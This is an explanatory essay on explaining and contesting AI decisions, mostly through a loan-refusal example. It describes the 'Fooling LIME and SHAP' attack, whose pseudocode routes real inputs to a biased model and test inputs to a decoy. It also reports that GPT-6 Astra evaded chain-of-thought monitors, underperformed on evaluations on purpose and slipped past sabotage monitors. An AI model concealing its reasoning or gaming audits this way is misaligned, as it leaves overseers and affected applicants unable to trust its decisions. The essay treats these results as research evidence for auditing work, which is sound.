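The choice of distance can decide which explanation an applicant gets. Suppose a 58-year-old applicant would be approved with €400 more income or if they were four years younger, and the distance divides each change by the feature's typical variation, which is €400 for income and 8 years for age. The income change then has a distance of 1 and the age change has a distance of 0.5. The closest counterfactual is therefore "if you had been 54", which is useless as advice. The lender could stop the search from changing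 age, but then no applicant would learn from these explanations that age mattered.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. With a basic distance measure, the search gave some students impossible values for race and raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. The results were more plausible with the recommended distance measure and only valid values for race. For the Black students in the example, reaching an average predicted grade required a higher exam score and a change of race to white.

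This is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In the loan example, the advice to earn €2,800 doesn't mention age, yet a 40-year-old with the applicant's current income would have scored 14.

These explanations also assume that everything else stays the same. If the applicant needs a year to raise their income to €2,800, they will be 59 and score −1. By then they would need €2,900.

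### An accurate explanation of a forbidden refusal

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that age contributed −18 and income +4, and that an income of €2,800 would have led to approval. Both explanations are accurate for this model, as anyone with the formula can check. But neither shows that the lender's policy forbids the refusal.

The policy check depended on the co-signer's age and the size of the payments, but the model uses neither. A faithful explanation can't list the co-signer's age as a factor, because it had no effect on the output. That lack of effect is the problem, and finding it requires comparing the file with the policy.

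The explanations could make the mistake harder to notice. A clerk who sees that age had the largest effect might remember R1 and cite it in the refusal letter without checking whether R2 applies. According to the counterfactual, the applicant needs to earn another €400 a month to get the loan, but the policy gives the lender no ground to refuse it now. Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc methods supply the wrong kind of reason even when they work as intended.

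### Attributions that disagree

Faithfulness is easy to check for the loan score, but people use these methods mainly on models they can't read. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they had limited to 10 inputs per prediction, so they knew which inputs mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is a good result, but those models didn't need explaining, and the same test is impossible when nobody knows which inputs matter.

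An obvious alternative is to compare several explanation methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where one method indicated that a past bankruptcy had counted towards refusal and another indicated that it had counted against refusal.

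Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the overlap between the most important inputs in two explanations. If one method's top two are age and income and another's are age and postcode, the overlap is 50%. They found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model and data. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

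Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. Suppose SHAP compared the applicant with a typical refused applicant, aged 60 with an income of €1,900, instead of the average one. That person scores −11, so age would contribute +2 and income +5. Age counts against the applicant in the first list and in their favour in the second, yet both lists are correct. The first explains why the score is lower than average, and the second explains why it is higher than a typical refused applicant's. An applicant who receives only the second list could easily conclude that their age helped them.

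*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 paper, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would reduce confusion somewhat, but the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

### Models built to fool explanations

An organisation might also want to hide what its model does. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how it could. The trick relies on the altered copies that both methods submit to the model, because many of them look nothing like real people. The researchers trained a detector to tell real files from altered ones, then combined two models:

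```
if the file looks real:     use the biased model
if the file looks altered:  use a harmless model
```

The biased model based its decisions entirely on race in two datasets, including the COMPAS data, and entirely on sex in German loan records. The harmless model used a decoy input unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and the size of the repayments relative to income in the German records.

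With one decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first instead of race for every test case in both race datasets. For the German loans, it ranked repayments first in 91% of cases. SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy, the attack moved race or sex out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but with two, it moved race out of first place in only 67% and 71%. The versions built to fool SHAP also changed some real decisions, matching the original biased model in 75% to 91% of cases. *SHLIME*, a 2025 paper, proposes a defence against these attacks.

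The attack requires deliberate deception, which is probably rare, and other methods can easily catch it. A model that decides purely on race has a selection ratio of zero on real files, so it would fail even the crude four-fifths test. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large statistical comparisons to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do. But the experiment also matters for honest lenders, because it shows how much LIME and SHAP depend on a model's behaviour with unrealistic inputs. An ordinary model may also behave strangely on such inputs, since it had none to learn from.

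### What a chain of thought leaves out

A language model that handles the loan would receive the file and some instructions, write out its reasoning, and then give a recommendation. Each piece of text it produces depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning can influence the recommendation, which a post hoc explanation cannot do. But the file can also influence the recommendation in ways that do not appear in the reasoning.

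Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these percentages may not hold for current models, but the test is still useful.

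A lender could test whether its language model's stated reasoning leaves out a factor that affects its recommendations. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 40 of 50 runs on an applicant's file, but in only 10 of 50 when the applicant's age is changed from 58 to 40. The repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same file. Here, age affects the recommendation, so if the reasoning in the 40 refusals discusses only whether the payments are affordable, it omits an important factor. A mention of age wouldn't prove that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, since a model can discuss a fact that has no effect on that answer.

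#### GPT-6 Astra

Newer models don't necessarily have more informative chains of thought. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

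The overview does not quantify the decline. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes it as "substantial" and present at most output lengths. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

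These results show that Astra can produce reasoning that conceals what it is doing. This makes the test with the changed age more useful, because that test doesn't rely on the model's own account. The results don't show how often Astra's reasoning would omit something important about a loan, since no sensible lender would instruct its model to hide its reasons.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation without written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

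#### Where the cited norms come from

A language model can also cite norms, which LIME and SHAP cannot. A recommendation might include the sentence "the loan ends after the borrower turns 67", which looks like a justification. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun et al., 2026) studied how training and instructions change the norms that models cite.

One study took three fairly small models (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B) and made two further versions of each by fine-tuning, which means giving a trained model extra training. One version was trained on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and the other on reversed rules that another language model had written to favour self-interest. All versions then faced 100 dilemmas in which they had to choose an action and give a reason. In some, an assistant discovered that its user was keeping a secret from a partner. In others, an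 administrator found that favouritism had decided an appointment. Each version was tested with no special instructions, with instructions to follow norms, and with instructions to break them.

Two of the researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. These are the results for LLaMA:

| Version | Instructions | Main kinds of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 40% safety rules, 40% moral principles |
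| Trained on reversed rules | None | 85% self-interest |
| Original | Break norms | 85% self-interest |
| All three | Follow norms | 100% moral principles |

A few lines of instructions changed the cited reasons about as much as the extra training did, and could also cancel the training's effect. The size of the effect is less certain. The sample had 180 answers across nine conditions, or about 20 for each, so the true rate reported as 85% could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Results also differed between the other models. After training on reversed rules, about 65% of Pixtral's reasons were self-interested, while about 70% of Qwen's still appealed to moral principles.

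Some of the changed reasons sounded respectable. In a case where executives had intervened improperly, the original LLaMA chose to reveal this for the sake of transparency. The version trained on reversed rules chose to state that an investigation had found no issues, citing confidentiality and the risk of reputational damage. It also tended to give "set clear boundary", a phrase normally associated with safety, as a reason to withhold information.

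On a separate set of 1,819 test items, 63.4% of this version's answers were wrong but consistent with the rule it gave. Nguyen and colleagues worry that people will find a consistent account of a harmful action harder to challenge than a muddled one. That seems right, but the 63.4% is uncertain because the two model judges had a kappa of only 0.25 on whether an answer's stated rule matched its action. The reversed training texts were also longer and used a larger vocabulary than the originals, so some of the changes may reflect style.

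The study examined short reasons rather than long chains of thought, and it didn't test whether the reasons were faithful. Nguyen and colleagues argue that even an unfaithful reason is useful to an auditor, because it is evidence of the model's training and instructions. Such a reason is less useful to the applicant. If the lender's instructions mention R1, the model may cite R1 in its refusals whether or not the rule influenced the decision. An auditor who reads the reasons should therefore also see the instructions and the fine-tuning data.

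### Looking inside the model

OpenAI's overview calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Auditors could, for example, examine a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes between input and output. Suppose a lender removes the applicant's sex from the file but suspects that its language model infers it from the applicant's first name and job. A researcher could train a small program, called a probe, to predict sex from the model's representations. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain that information, but the model might not use it. The researcher would then alter the pattern that represents sex and run the file again. If the recommendation changes, the change is evidence that the inferred sex influenced this decision.

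This can reveal an influence of sex that the other methods would probably miss. LIME and SHAP can't list sex because it isn't an input, and the chain of thought might never mention it. But the result covers only the characteristic the researcher thought to test. Altering one pattern may also disturb others, so the recommendation might change for an unrelated reason.

A complete account of how a model reached a decision is hard to get. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal steps between a prompt and an answer, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Methods may have improved since, but a lender or hospital needs an explanation for every person who asks. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that pay to use a model over the internet usually don't have.

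A simpler test is enough for many suspicions. If the applicant thinks that age was decisive, the lender can change the age in the file and run the model again, which takes minutes and works with any model. Examining internal representations is worth the extra effort mainly when the suspected influence isn't something the lender can change in the file.

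## Justifying a decision and answering a challenge to it

An accurate explanation of why the lender refused the loan does not show whether the lender was entitled to refuse it. Philosophers describe this gap by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they move anybody.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a man who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the blood service will test for it. His wish to find out is his motivating reason, but it doesn't justify the donation, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

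### The argument for justification

Babic and colleagues use this distinction to argue that people should ask for justifications of AI decisions instead of explanations. Their argument has six steps:

1. An explanation should supply the motivating reason, which for a model means whatever actually produced the output.
2. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP can't do this for an opaque model, because they describe a simpler approximation of it.
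3. These methods don't supply normative reasons either, because fitting an approximation involves no moral reasoning.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can find those without opening the model.
5. Normative reasons are what decision subjects mainly need.
6. People can therefore trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

The claim about post hoc methods is slightly too strong, since rerunning the model with only the age changed involves no approximation. The argument still holds, because we can know that age affected the decision without knowing whether the lender may use age.

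Babic and colleagues' argument depends more on the claim about what decision subjects need, which they support with a comparison to appeal courts. A US federal appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors in the trial judge's stated reasons. The appeal judges may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor tends to side with the police, but they still review the stated reasons. The trial judge may not know what really caused the decision either.

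The comparison shows that a legal system can hold judges to account without knowing what they were thinking. But a trial judge writes the reasons for her own decision, while somebody else usually has to write the justification for a model's output. The appeals court can also avoid re-examining the facts because both sides could dispute them at the trial. A loan applicant may never have seen the file, so a review of an AI decision has to check the facts as well.

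#### The kidney queue

In another example, a patient named Tom wants to know why an algorithm placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would compare him with other patients on need, chances of a successful transplant and the healthy years each could expect afterwards. It could also be subject to absolute limits, such as a rule that race must never count.

Some queues are very hard to justify. Suppose the first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health, including Tom at number 57. Babic and colleagues consider the possible defence that the hospital drew the order at random. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but normally not for organs.

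A random draw would put all the white patients first less than once in a trillion trillion attempts, so Tom could reasonably demand proof that the draw took place. That proof would be evidence about how the queue was produced, so the justification would have to include part of an explanation, as it does when a rule forbids using race.

#### Could justification replace transparency?

Some philosophers hold that a system doesn't need to be transparent if people can justify its outputs. Models often rely on proxies, which are inputs that tend to accompany what matters. Suppose a model recommends home nursing for a patient because of her postcode, where many people live alone in buildings without lifts. A faithful explanation would cite the postcode. The nurse needs a different reason, which is that this patient lives alone on the fourth floor and can't manage the stairs.

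On this view, an auditor could also detect unequal treatment by comparing the justifications in different files.

This is right about the reason the nurse needs, but knowing about the proxy is still useful. A nurse who knows that the model relies on the postcode knows when to doubt the model, for instance when a patient has just moved in with her daughter.

### When the motive matters

The hardest cases for the argument are decisions that have a sound justification but were made for a forbidden reason. Suppose another applicant's payments would take 40% of their income. R3 permits refusal, and the lender cites it truthfully. But the lender's model usually recommends waiving R3 for such applicants unless they have foreign-sounding names, as this one does. The justification satisfies the written policy but omits the applicant's name, which decided the case.

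Courts care about some motives. Evidence that a judge took a bribe is a reason to reopen a case even if the written judgment seems sound, and discrimination cases often depend on what influenced a decision. Babic and colleagues accept the point about bribery in a footnote but treat it as an extreme exception.

That answer works reasonably well for judges, because bribery is rare and a court can presume good faith until someone produces evidence against it. It works less well for a model trained on past decisions, which may have learned to penalise a group without anyone intending it. The lender should have to support the presumption with evidence, for example by comparing approval rates across groups or by changing only the names in a sample of files and running the model again.

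Another example from Babic and colleagues, about flu, supports the same point. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. This may be defensible if the white patients were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital was worse at recognising illness in Black patients. To judge whether the gap is defensible, the hospital has to find out why it arose.

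Kolářová and Schmude likewise warn that, without explanations as evidence, an institution can write justifications that satisfy readers while its system discriminates. They regard explanation and justification as complementary, which seems the better position wherever a norm restricts what may influence a decision.

### Building a justification

Babic and colleagues wouldn't expect a justification for each trade by a high-frequency trading system, but they think people have a strong claim to one when a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For cases in between, they suggest providing one on request. They value requiring justifications partly as a check on power, since even a false justification gives others a definite claim to investigate. A justification can also show respect to people who don't get what they need. They acknowledge that an institution might use justifications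 merely to placate people, which they don't consider a good reason to require them.

#### From a proof trace

Where the norm is a written rule, a proof trace already contains most of the material. If the co-signer in the loan case were 60 instead of 50, the trace would support a refusal, and the letter could give these reasons:

- The loan would end when the applicant is 68.
- The policy allows the lender to refuse loans that end after the borrower turns 67.
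- The exception for co-signers under 55 doesn't apply, because the co-signer is 60.

Each reason corresponds to a rule or a fact, so the applicant can check them one at a time.

In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer developed a framework that ties both justifications and challenges to norms. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) like the idea but consider the framework difficult to apply, because somebody has to write all the norms in logic and rank the arguments by strength. The loan policy would meet both conditions easily because it has only four rules and its exceptions are explicit, but a hospital's duty to provide "appropriate care" would not.

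#### From a stated goal and evidence

An institution can also justify a system as a whole by publishing its goal and showing that the system meets it. Kolářová and Schmude describe a two-part account in which the institution states the norm behind the decisions and provides records showing that it followed that norm. If the records don't match the norm, people can hold the institution responsible.

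They propose four principles: such a justification should describe norms and values instead of mechanisms, include several points of view, invite disagreement, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

As an illustration, Kolářová and Schmude drafted two information sheets about the planned Austrian system for rating jobseekers. One gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong rating could harm somebody. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution gave for the system. They suggest that a further sheet could describe whether the system meets those principles in use. That sheet seems essential, because a list of principles doesn't show that anybody followed them.

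Letting people help choose a system's goal may make unwelcome decisions easier to accept. Kolářová and Schmude cite a system for distributing donated food, whose designers let local community members decide how much priority to give factors such as travel time and income. Participants became more willing to accept the system's decisions, even when a donation went elsewhere. This is useful evidence about acceptance, but people can also accept bad decisions.

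#### From a responsible official

A third option is for an official to read the file, decide whether the norms support the outcome, and sign the reasons. The official can consider circumstances that the rule-makers never thought of. Babic and colleagues add that having to justify a decision may improve it by making the decision-maker stop and think. The main risk is that an official who has already seen the model's recommendation will look for reasons to support it.

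### Whether a program should write it

Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating justifications, at least for now. They argue that no collection of facts can determine which ethical principle people should adopt. A program might find out what most people believe, but majorities can be wrong, and slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

An opposing proposal would add a second model that writes an argument for each output of the first. One reason to do this is that an argument for an indefensible decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, and an expert who notices the mistake will know to reject the decision.

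This depends on the expert noticing, and language models are good at writing plausible arguments. Nguyen and colleagues found that a few lines of instructions could greatly change the reasons a model cited. One safeguard would be to ask the second model to argue for approval as well as refusal. If the two arguments look equally convincing, neither is much evidence about which decision is right.

The disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different tasks in mind. The objections to automation apply mainly to decisions that take moral judgement, such as whether age should be a ground for refusal at all, or whether an unusual applicant deserves an exception. Working out that a ten-year loan to a 58-year-old ends after the age of 67 takes no such judgement, and a program will do it more reliably than a tired clerk. It would be sensible for a program to draft the justification from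 the encoded rules and for a person with authority over exceptions to approve it.

### A challenge as a dialogue

A justification is more useful if the decision subject can answer it. Contestation is a challenge that somebody with the power to change the decision must answer. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating contestation as a formal dialogue in which the decision subject and a representative of the institution take turns making arguments. The model remains a black box throughout. A challenge can concern the data that went into the model, the model itself or the resulting decision.

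They list seven kinds of argument, and these are examples of how a loan applicant might use them:

| Basis of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Values | It is unfair to judge applicants by their age. |
| Norms | The policy forbids refusals without a listed ground. |
| Factual error | The applicant earns €2,800 a month, and the file has €2,400. |
| Wrong norm, or a norm wrongly applied | The lender included rent when it applied the 35% limit on loan payments. |
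| Wrong "counts as" rule | The lender treated the applicant's adult daughter as a dependant. |
| Similarity | The lender approved somebody with the same age, income and loan. |
| Counterexample | The lender claimed that only a shorter loan would meet the policy, but a younger co-signer would also do. |

The list is illustrative, and each institution would have to decide which arguments to allow.

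Every argument has a conclusion and usually premises that support it. The weakest form is a supposition, which asserts its conclusion without premises. The other side can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which works like asking "why?". An association argument supports its conclusion with other claims, as in "the loan ends after the borrower turns 67, so there is a ground for refusal". The other side can deny one of those claims or offer a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion. Perception arguments are the strongest. They rest on recorded facts, such as the date of birth on an identity card, but the other side can still challenge a record that is wrong.

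The dialogue ends when one side can't produce a strong enough reply. If the representative fails, the appeal succeeds, and if the decision subject fails, the decision stands.

#### The refused loan on appeal

With the original facts, an appeal against the refused loan could go like this:

1. The lender asserts that it may refuse the loan, and the applicant denies it. The lender now has to give a reason.
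2. The lender cites R1, because the loan ends when the applicant is 68. The applicant accepts the dates.
3. The applicant cites R2, because the co-signer is 50, and an identity card proves it. The policy makes R2 an exception to R1, so the applicant's argument is stronger.
4. The lender considers R3, the only other ground in the policy. Payments take 30% of the applicant's income, which is below the 35% limit, so R3 doesn't help.
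5. The lender has no further argument. The appeal succeeds and the refusal falls.

This result depends on R0, which requires the lender to have a listed ground for refusal. If the policy instead let the lender refuse anyone unless a rule prohibited it, defeating R1 wouldn't be enough, and the applicant would have to find a rule prohibiting the refusal.

The result also depends on what the applicant knows. An applicant who had never heard of R2 would lose at step 3, even though the policy would still forbid the refusal. Dignum and colleagues describe a tree containing every possible dialogue about a case, and a program could search it for replies that the applicant has missed. Alternatively, the lender could be required to check its whole policy for exceptions before defending a refusal. Either safeguard would make the outcome depend less on the applicant's skill in arguing.

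The paper presents a research idea and mentions a prototype of an automated arbitrator, but it doesn't test the idea on real disputes. Dignum and colleagues note that automated arbitration would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and that people might want to contest the list too. The list could determine the outcome of some cases. If payments took 40% of the applicant's income, the lender could fall back on R3, and the applicant's best reply might be that the lender had waived R3 for somebody similar. A lender that excluded arguments from similarity would block this challenge, which is the most likely to expose discrimination. Even if the list allowed the argument, the applicant would need information about other people's loans.

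### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An applicant may also want to challenge the prediction behind a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues separate what the lender would ideally decide from what the evidence warrants and what the model actually does. For a loan, the three decisions are:

```
ideal:      approve if the applicant would in fact repay
warranted:  approve if P(repay | true values of the inputs) > threshold
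actual:     approve if model(recorded values of the inputs) > threshold
```

The threshold reflects how much risk the lender has chosen to accept. If the actual decision differs from the warranted one, the lender has misjudged the applicant by its own standards and should reverse the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods can't establish this, even when combined with correct intuitions about how decisions should work. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that an applicant would have been approved with an extra €10 a month, and everybody agrees that €10 shouldn't matter. The model must then be wrong about either the real applicant or the nearly identical hypothetical one, but the mistake could be approving the hypothetical applicant rather than rejecting the real one.

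LIME provides even weaker grounds. Suppose it indicates that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, when a larger request should lower it. If LIME's approximation is close enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar applicant, but the error may be too small to change any decision. Similar limits apply to Anchors, which looks for conditions under which a model's decision rarely changes among similar cases.

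These results don't cover ethical objections, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a norm forbids any use of race, a counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race is direct evidence of a violation, even if the prediction is accurate. The original refusal also breaks the loan policy, whatever the applicant's risk of default.

For challenges to the prediction itself, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence.

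#### Comparable models that disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its starting point. Different choices can produce models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to train a random sample of such models and to tell each decision subject how much the models disagree about their case.

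Suppose 70 of 100 comparable models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. If approval is the warranted decision, 70% of the models are wrong about this person. If refusal is warranted, 30% are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

```
chance of error >= min(share that approve, share that refuse)
```

This assumes that the recorded facts are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

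The 30% isn't the probability that this refusal is wrong. The formula gives the same figure if 70 models approve and 30 refuse, although an applicant whom most models would accept surely has a better case against a refusal. The figure also can't reveal mistakes that all the models share because they learned from the same data. Still, a 70 to 30 split is a good reason for a person to review the file, since a different random number might have reversed the outcome.

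#### Wrong facts

A mistake in the file can give the applicant a stronger case. Suppose a clerk entered an income of €2,400, but the applicant's payslips show €2,800. With the correct income, the invented scoring formula from the previous section would approve the loan. The lender can't dismiss this evidence without casting doubt on its own model.

To find such mistakes, applicants need to see the data that the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues also want to let them try a limited set of other values in the model to learn whether a correction would change the decision. They acknowledge that this access might expose a company's proprietary information.

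#### Facts the model never used

A model can make the best possible prediction from its inputs and still miss something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. A professor would consider this evidence, but a model with a fixed set of inputs can't. Similarly, a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that the model's inputs don't include.

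If predictions make the best possible use of the available facts, adding more facts provably never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But in practice, a lender has no model that includes a new fact, so a person has to judge how much it matters, and the applicant has to make the case.

The proof concerns the average over all applicants and assumes the additional fact is known for each of them. Real applicants will mention a new job but perhaps not a new debt, so a reviewer who considers only what they volunteer will approve too many. The reviewer can reduce this problem by also asking for related records, such as a current list of debts.

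### When the policy is the problem

All these challenges leave the lender's rules and goals in place. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation. The experts stressed that explanations and challenges don't work if the policy behind a system is flawed. They also distinguished court cases from other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones.

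The interviews used the example of a French system that predicts welfare fraud. It covers 13 million households, and the agency selects about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. A family that corrects a mistake in its own file may escape an investigation, but the system will still score everyone else the same way. In October 2024, civil society organisations criticised the whole system as discriminatory and ineffective.

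A 58-year-old loan applicant without a co-signer is in a similar position. R1 applies and R2 doesn't, so the applicant has to challenge R1 itself. One person's promise to repay is weak evidence against a general rule. A group of older borrowers would have a better case if the lender's records showed that people whose loans run past age 67 repay as reliably as other borrowers.

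## How explanations change what people decide

An accurate explanation can still fail to help the person who reads it. Professionals such as loan officers and doctors need to accept a model's right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. People affected by a decision need to understand it well enough to judge whether to challenge it. An explanation that helps one group may not help the other. Researchers have studied both groups, mostly by giving explanations to some people but not to others and comparing what they do.

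### Appropriate reliance

People rely on advice appropriately when they follow it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Suppose a loan officer receives 100 recommendations from a model, and 80 of them are right:

| | Officer follows | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (80)** | 60: appropriate | 20: underreliance |
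| **Advice is wrong (20)** | 12: overreliance | 8: appropriate |

The officer responds appropriately to 68 recommendations (60 + 8). Following all of them blindly would have given 80.

Now suppose that explanations make the officer 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong. The officer then follows 68 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones, and the total number of correct decisions rises from 68 to 74. The total rises only because the model is usually right; the officer is no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the model were right half the time, the same change would leave the total where it was. A useful experiment therefore has to report the two rows separately.

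*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a gain of this kind from adding written explanations to the advice of a multimodal AI system, which combines different types of input. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the system gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

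### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes ignore AI advice that would have helped them, though overreliance gets most of the attention. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment about fake hotel reviews. Participants judged whether a review was genuine, saw the verdict of a model that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answer. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with the model's help. Buijsman concludes that the model's greater accuracy made no difference because people didn't follow its advice.

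That conclusion does not account for how the researchers chose the reviews. Each participant judged 16, and the model was right about exactly eight. Participants were slightly more accurate than the model on these reviews, so following it more often would not have helped.

The two accuracy figures also come from the group that received no explanations. A second group saw the same advice with the influential words highlighted by LIME, and its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The next table shows how often people changed their answer when the model disagreed with them:

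| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| With highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% |

Without explanations, people were almost as likely to switch when the model was wrong as when it was right. The highlighting seems to have helped a little, but the increase in the first column was only just statistically significant, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

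#### The recruiters

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to pick candidates for interview based on their mathematical ability. Some worked alone. The others got recommendations from a system that they knew was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The paper's best-known finding is that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% system because they put in less effort.

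There is good evidence that recruiters with the 85% system made less effort than those with the 75% system. They spent about 20 seconds on each application, as did recruiters working alone, while those with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds more. The evidence that they made worse decisions is weaker. The gap is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06) on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the two groups got roughly 74% and 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did slightly better than recruiters working alone, who got 72%.

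The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how each group went wrong, per 100 applications:

| System | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 1 | 23 |
| Right 85% of the time | 7 | 18 |

The better system led to more overreliance, as Dell'Acqua predicted. But underreliance caused most of the mistakes with both systems, and recruiters with the 85% system would have made fewer mistakes if they had always followed its recommendations. Even those who knew their system was almost never wrong overrode it about 15% of the time.

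None of the recruiters received explanations, so the study is evidence about attention. It does not show whether an explanation would have kept any of them alert or persuaded them to accept good advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

The most worrying result for explanations comes from a 2023 JAMA study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians nine vignettes, short descriptions of invented or adapted cases. Each patient had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians assessed whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

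Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Accuracy fell by 11.3% when the predictions came from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

The explanations faithfully showed the problem, but that wasn't enough to protect the patient. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighting had a good reason to reject the prediction. Perhaps many didn't understand it, or took it as further information about the patient instead of a warning about the model.

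Explanations added little in another study of working doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the model. The last increase was not statistically significant. Because the stages came in a fixed order, some of the gain from the predictions might reflect practice or a second look. The review rated only eight of the studies it included, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

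Some studies that found benefits from explanations had designs that could hardly have shown harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Explanations that led people to follow all advice, right or wrong, would also have improved accuracy in this study. The researchers acknowledge the limitation and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

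### Explanations from language models

A language model can write an explanation for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one, so its explanations might be especially persuasive. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two experiments. The first, a large controlled study, varied three features of a model's responses. Explanations by themselves made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were less likely to accept an incorrect answer when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

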